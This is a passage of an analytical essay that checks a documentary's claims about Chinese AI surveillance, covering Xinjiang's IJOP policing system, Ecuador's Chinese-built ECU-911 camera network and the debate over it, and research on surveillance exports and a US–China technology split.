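At the 2022 panel, Mozur said local police make such systems manageable by watching for a list of perhaps 300 people rather than everyone. The list includes people such as thieves, dissidents and petitioners (people who take complaints to higher officials), and the software logs each apparent sighting. It can also send an alarm, for instance when a petitioner approaches the railway station. Mozur thought this extremely effective where police used it well, but said that some were terrible at it. *An Invisible Cage*, by Mozur, Xiao and Liu, called the newer tools for predicting crime and protest "largely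 unproven" that same year.

China has no single national social credit score for each citizen. The system consists mostly of separate blacklists, for example of people who ignore court debts, along with some local points schemes. The film's narrator describes high and low numbers as if a national score existed, although Xiao Qiang says soon afterwards that there was no final system yet.

### The film's account of Xinjiang

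The narrator starts with the 2009 protests and riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in which nearly 200 people died. The film then moves quickly to surveillance and camps, leaving out the deadly attacks by Uyghur militants in 2014, after which Xi ordered a harder line. Without knowing about those attacks, a viewer cannot understand why Beijing describes the campaign as counterterrorism, though they do not justify mass detention. Spending on internal security in Xinjiang reached nearly $8.4 billion in 2017, six times the 2012 figure.

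The phrase "test lab for the surveillance state" has some support, since police from other provinces visited to study the methods and two rich coastal provinces tried the software. Because Beijing published no count, the figure of up to a million detainees was an estimate, but it was well established by 2019. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) traced it to estimates cited by a UN panel.

The weakest part is the description of an AI system that supposedly predicts terrorism. It refers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Corporation built. Chris Buckley and Mozur examined the police app for it in May 2019, as did Human Rights Watch. In outline, the system works like this:

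1. Checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations and shops record people's faces and identity cards. Officials visit homes and type in more. The database for the city of Kashgar drew on 68 billion records.
2. The computer compares the records with a list of behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious. Examples are long trips abroad and unusually high electricity use. Officers can also report that someone has stopped using a smartphone, avoids the front door or has refuelled another person's car.
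3. If something fits, the system flags the person and alerts the police. It can also set off an alarm whenever that person tries to leave the neighbourhood or enters a public place.
4. An officer questions the person, often searches their phone and enters the answers in the app.
5. Officials decide whether to release the person, keep watching them, send them to a camp or start a criminal case.

The computer does the matching and flagging, while people supply much of the data and make the decisions. Most of the known criteria are simple rules that need no deep learning. Buckley and Mozur reported that the databases were not fully integrated and that the authorities relied on hundreds of thousands of officers and neighbourhood monitors. Even facial recognition matters less than it seems. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* recounts how a student named Vera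 Zhou set off an alarm at a shopping centre in 2019. She could pass as a member of the Han majority, but her identity card listed her as Hui, another Muslim group.

Human involvement does little to protect people if officials act on nearly every flag. A police bulletin from June 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published less than three weeks after the broadcast, covers one week in southern Xinjiang. IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious that week. Officials sent 15,683 (64%) to the camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. They can hardly have examined each case carefully at that speed.

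### Mozur's interviews and the later evidence

Mozur does not appear in the film's Xinjiang segment, but he had discussed the region elsewhere that spring. He told Amanpour and Company that even with "just a million people in camps", the threat was enough to terrify everyone else in daily life. *Surveillance in China will affect you* (Hurst, 2019) collects a radio interview and articles in which he described working in Kashgar. Seven men followed him and took down the details of anyone he spoke to, so interviewing residents was too dangerous. Police at checkpoints searched his phone and often deleted pictures. Because of these conditions, much of the evidence comes from documents, software and exiles.

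Leaked files have since added much detail. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. IJOP had flagged one woman for links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. In May 2022 news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, taken from police computers, which included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and internal orders to shoot people who tried to escape.

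The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. The assessment, which is a legal judgement and not a court's verdict, found serious human rights violations and concluded that the scale of arbitrary and discriminatory detention might amount to crimes against humanity. Five weeks later, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating it.

After the Times published leaked documents in November 2019, the Xinjiang government called the reporting "total nonsense and a pack of lies". Taddonio pointed out that officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity. In December 2019 the regional governor said that all the "trainees" in the camps, which Beijing calls vocational centres, had graduated. Beijing rejected the UN assessment as disinformation invented by anti-China forces. There were deadly attacks before the campaign and few if any afterwards,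 so Beijing has a real security argument, but it does not explain why officials would detain someone over a sister's phone calls.

Police plans for AI have continued to grow. The AI Incident Database describes a September 2021 contract for about 3,000 facial recognition cameras in Henan, the province that includes Zhengzhou, to track people including foreign journalists and international students. Nobody has confirmed that the cameras went into operation. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. Two months later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese authorities were bringing AI into policing, courts and prisons, and were developing language models for Uyghur and Tibetan that could help them monitor what people write.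 These models could process far more messages than the officers who searched phones at checkpoints in 2019.

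## Chinese surveillance exports and the forecast of a divided world

In his last two passages, Mozur turns from surveillance inside China to what China builds and sells abroad. He describes the Belt and Road Initiative as an attempt to gain "political leverage" through spending, with projects in Pakistan, Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia, Argentina and Africa. In the typical sale he sketches, China lends a government money and Chinese companies build something like a dam. The sellers then offer a camera system for the emergency services as an extra. For $300 million, the buyer gets "a ton of cameras" and a main centre where police officers watch the footage.

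He calls these systems "lower-level" and "manual observation-type things", not yet advanced AI. This is easy to miss in the film because Nury Turkel has just warned that other governments are copying Xinjiang.

### Ecuador's emergency network

Mozur knew this kind of sale best from his reporting on Ecuador. In April 2019 he, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan published a New York Times investigation of ECU-911, the country's emergency-response and camera network. *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador* (SilvanoHdz, 2019), a detailed summary of the article, traces the idea to the 2008 Olympics, when Beijing was collecting footage from 300,000 cameras, which impressed a visiting Ecuadorian delegation. The Chinese state-owned company CEIEC and the telecoms company Huawei supplied the system, which by 2019 had about 4,300 cameras and 16 monitoring centres with more than 3,000 staff.

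The China Development Bank, a state bank, lent about $240 million for Ecuador's ECU 911 security service, according to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, an entry in a database of Chinese lending. The money probably came out of a $2 billion loan from 2011, at a fixed interest rate of 7.159% over eight years. That loan required Ecuador's state oil company to sell at least 72,000 barrels of oil a day to PetroChina. PetroChina paid for the oil into an account at the lending bank, where Ecuador had to keep at least 130% of the next repayment, so the bank would already hold the money if Ecuador missed a payment.

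Most of this fits Mozur's sketch, including the dam, since Ecuador also borrowed from China for hydroelectric plants. The price is a little lower than the one he gave. AidData lists about $25 million in later Chinese gifts to ECU-911, which would bring the total to $265 million. Mozur may have been rounding up or combining several sales.

The Belt and Road label fits less well. Ecuador signed the contracts in 2011, two years before China launched the initiative, and joined only in 2018. Argentina, also on Mozur's list, joined in 2022. He is describing an older Chinese practice of lending money for work by Chinese companies, which the initiative extended and named.

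Mozur's remarks in the film do not include the investigation's most serious finding. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in its summary that the footage went to the police and also to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, which had a reputation for political violence against the opposition. The agency had access 24 hours a day, according to OODA Loop's *Made in China, Exported to the World*. A former head of the agency told the Times that President Rafael Correa's government had used the technology against its opponents.

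### The case against the Times article

*La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023) calls the article biased and makes three objections to it.

1. The reporters worked under President Lenín Moreno, who had broken with Correa, his former mentor, and was denouncing him as corrupt and authoritarian. They consulted nobody linked to Correa's government, and so repeated one side's account of a political feud.
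2. They ignored Ecuador's own reasons for building the network, such as public demand for more security, and the fact that Ecuadorians ran it.
3. Intelligence officials deny that they used ECU-911 to watch citizens. They could see the video but rarely looked at it, because it gave them no strategic information. For daily analysis they used Watson, an AI product from the American company IBM.

The second objection has the best evidence. From 2008 an Ecuadorian commission studied projects in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. It took its model for video monitoring from Britain and for emergency calls from the United States. The storage equipment came from the American company Hewlett Packard, and British police specialists trained some of the operators. Between 2012 and 2016 the centres took about 62 million calls, of which 10 million were real emergencies. The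 government therefore wanted the system for more than spying on its critics.

But China offered the financing on condition that CEIEC did the work, and only CEIEC's technicians changed the software. The Times reporters also paid more attention to Ecuador's side than the objection suggests. In SilvanoHdz's summary, the Ecuadorian visitors decide to take the system home, and residents complain that the cameras often fail but say they feel safer with them.

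The objection about sources is fair, but it applies to the critics too. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane quote five interviews, all with current or former officials. Two of the five had run ECU-911, and a third was helping to run it at the time. They quote no interviews with people who say the government watched them, such as Mario Pazmiño, a critic of Correa whose case the Times reported. In Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022), the activist Anaís Córdova says the state used ECU-911's images and phone sensors to locate environmental campaigners, but she offers no documents in support.

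The official's statement confirms the central fact, that the intelligence agency had access to the video. The explanation for rarely using it is weak, because following a single dissident through a city has little to do with strategic information. How often the agency used the video is still unknown. The critics are right that China did not impose a surveillance model on a passive country, but they go too far in calling the concerns unfounded. Mozur's account in the film holds either way, because he describes a sale, which requires a willing buyer.

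### ECU-911 since 2019

Ecuador's support contract with CEIEC ended in December 2018, before the film came out, and officials refused to renew it because they thought the company had raised its price arbitrarily. They had the source code but had never worked on it themselves. In November 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned CEIEC over its work for the Venezuelan government, making a new deal even harder for Ecuador because it uses the dollar as its currency. An official told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that updating the network without CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment.

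In 2021 an opposition legislator said 17% of the cameras, about 1,000, were past their useful life. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), an unsigned article without references, puts the share of broken cameras at more than 17% from 2022. This looks like the same figure with a changed meaning, since a camera can keep working past its planned life.

Ecuador has responded by connecting more cameras. By August 2026, 50 local governments had linked about 21,000 of theirs to ECU-911, according to Merizalde's *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911* (2026). That is more than three times as many as the network itself had at its peak. In June, ECU-911's director asked legislators for access to other public and private cameras in specific cases, according to the Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *ECU 911 plantea integrar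 cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. The Interior Ministry took over Quito's camera centre in August after finding stalled contracts and weaknesses in the data centres, as Teleamazonas' *Ministerio del Interior asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad* (2026) reported.

Criminals now seem to run their own cameras. In Guayaquil, Ecuador's largest port, officials and soldiers removed 25 cameras that the authorities said people were using to watch police operations (Sotomayor, 2026, *Retiran en Guayaquil cámaras ilegales que habrían sido usadas para vigilar operativos*). By late August, ECU-911 had taken down 1,150 clandestine cameras nationwide (Sotomayor, 2026, *Ecuador suma 1.150 cámaras retiradas*).

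Ecuador is also a good test of Mozur's claim about leverage. China had lent the country billions of dollars, and Xi Jinping had visited ECU-911's centre in Quito in 2016. Moreno moved Ecuador back towards the United States anyway. In 2021 his government signed a $3.5 billion financing agreement with Washington, on condition that Ecuador keep Huawei's 5G equipment out of its market. Mozur said only that the spending "attempts" to create leverage, and in Ecuador it mostly failed to do so. The United States used much the same method when it attached a condition about whose technology to buy to its own loan. On the Chinese side, CEIEC had the clearest leverage and used it to raise its price.

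### Who buys, and from whom

Determining whether Chinese companies sell mainly to autocracies requires evidence from more than one country. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, found by searching company websites and news reports. The deals involved 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems alone, China had 158 deals and Germany was second with 124. Israeli companies also sell abroad, for example to Brazil's federal police.

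The next table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Chinese companies do lean towards less democratic buyers. Beraja and colleagues found no such lean in China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. They also found almost none in American sales after allowing for differences such as wealth. But only about a quarter of the deals in the right-hand column came from China, so an autocrat who could not buy Chinese equipment would have plenty of other sellers.

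The timing of the purchases is more troubling. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, with no rise beforehand. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI during unrest. The autocracies and weak democracies seem to have wanted the equipment to control protest. The count of deals is imperfect, since it relies on publicly known deals and gives small and large contracts equal weight. It also includes some fairly ordinary security systems, such as the one the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao.

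In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter studied the effects of 153 Huawei projects, mostly phone and internet networks, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei, using countries that had received no such project and fitting the estimate to the recipient's record in the years before the project. They treated any later gap between the estimate and the recipient's actual record as Huawei's effect.

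In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring all rose after a project of $1 million or more, by about 20 to 25% of the average difference between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that difference. There was no clear effect in democracies. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient. When its president quietly set up a unit to collect confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices and the unit closed.

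These measures are experts' ratings, and an expert who sees Chinese companies arrive may assume that repression follows. Carter and Carter checked for this by running the same test on Chinese aid and weapons, and found no such effect. It is harder to rule out that a government already planning a crackdown bought the network for that purpose. In that case, Huawei would have made the repression easier without causing it.

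They also found that Huawei's projects went to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid, and that autocracies were no more likely than other countries to get one. This is compatible with the other result because every country needs a phone network, and Huawei's equipment can be 30% cheaper than its competitors'. Facial recognition, however, appeals especially to governments that fear their citizens.

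### Does "not yet" still hold?

Mozur's qualification was accurate for Ecuador, where the Times reported only that facial recognition was coming soon, but it was already becoming outdated elsewhere. In 2019 Uganda's security forces ordered a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei. Carter and Carter cite press reports that Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of the opposition leader Bobi Wine in 2018 and that Huawei engineers helped them use it. Huawei has denied this.

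Ecuador has since moved in the same direction. Diálogo Américas' *The Weight of China in Ecuador* describes drones, thermal cameras and AI as later additions to ECU-911. The magazine belongs to the US military's Southern Command, which has an interest in making Chinese equipment sound threatening. But Autonomía Digital notes that Ecuador also adopted rules for facial recognition in 2026, with impact assessments and human oversight, which suggests that someone plans to use it.

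Censorship has gone further. Huawei's networks often include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, with evidence of censorship in at least 18. In September 2025 Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had sold versions of China's national internet filter to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. These systems sort traffic automatically, so "manual observation" does not describe them, although much of the sorting needs no deep learning.

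Pakistan's filter also combines Chinese and Western technology. Geedge replaced equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine, and the new system has components from American and French companies. China also imports surveillance technology. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) describes how Chinese police use a network based on American technology to follow a rural family named Yang. The network sends their train tickets, hotel bookings and messages to the government. The family has tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times, and masked men have seized them, often before they could leave.

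### A "Bamboo Curtain"?

Amy Webb's "Bamboo Curtain" consists of shared networks, infrastructure and phones that shut out the West. She does not explain in the film how she reached her figure of 58 countries, and the number depends heavily on what one counts. Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, counted 18 countries with Chinese surveillance systems and 36 whose officials had received Chinese training in managing public opinion. By 2019 Huawei alone had installed "Safe City" systems in more than 100 countries.

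Buying Chinese surveillance equipment is a poor sign of political loyalty to China, whichever count of buyers one uses. Germany is one of the 18 buyers Freedom House counted, and Ecuador's network combined Chinese cameras, American storage and British training.

Nicholas Thompson makes a slightly different forecast, in which other countries have to pick either Chinese or American technology, as in the Cold War. The film's evidence is the dispute over Huawei. Canada had arrested the company's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, and American officials feared that Beijing could gain secret access to Huawei's 5G networks. Orville Schell argues in the film that Huawei would have to obey if the Communist Party called on it. That is a sound reason for caution about what the company could be made to do in future, but it is not evidence of spying.

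Thompson was partly right about 5G. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, and other American allies imposed bans or limits. Huawei kept most of its business in Africa, where it has built as much as 70% of the telecoms network. Meng returned to China in 2021 after reaching a deal with American prosecutors.

The Gulf states show why the split is incomplete. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove its Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, the kind of choice Thompson had in mind. But Emirati phone companies used Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, and Huawei had a cloud centre in Riyadh when Washington approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to a Saudi company in November 2025. Export controls give Washington a strong say over chips, but it has much less over other technology, such as phone networks and cloud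 services.

AI models are the hardest part to divide, because open Chinese models also run on American chips. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release. A government that uses R1 through either company is running a Chinese model in an American data centre, a combination that Thompson's forecast doesn't account for.

In June 2025 Mozur and Adam Satariano reported in the Times on a different division, citing Oxford University research on where AI computing power is located. Only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American companies ran 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The count covers large cloud providers and so misses many private and government machines, but it is good evidence that the United States and China dominate the supply.

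It also shows that few countries can make the choice Thompson imagined. Most have no such hub from either side, and their companies rent computing power from abroad. Staff at Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, told the reporters that they did their work in the early morning, when American programmers were asleep and the connection was faster.
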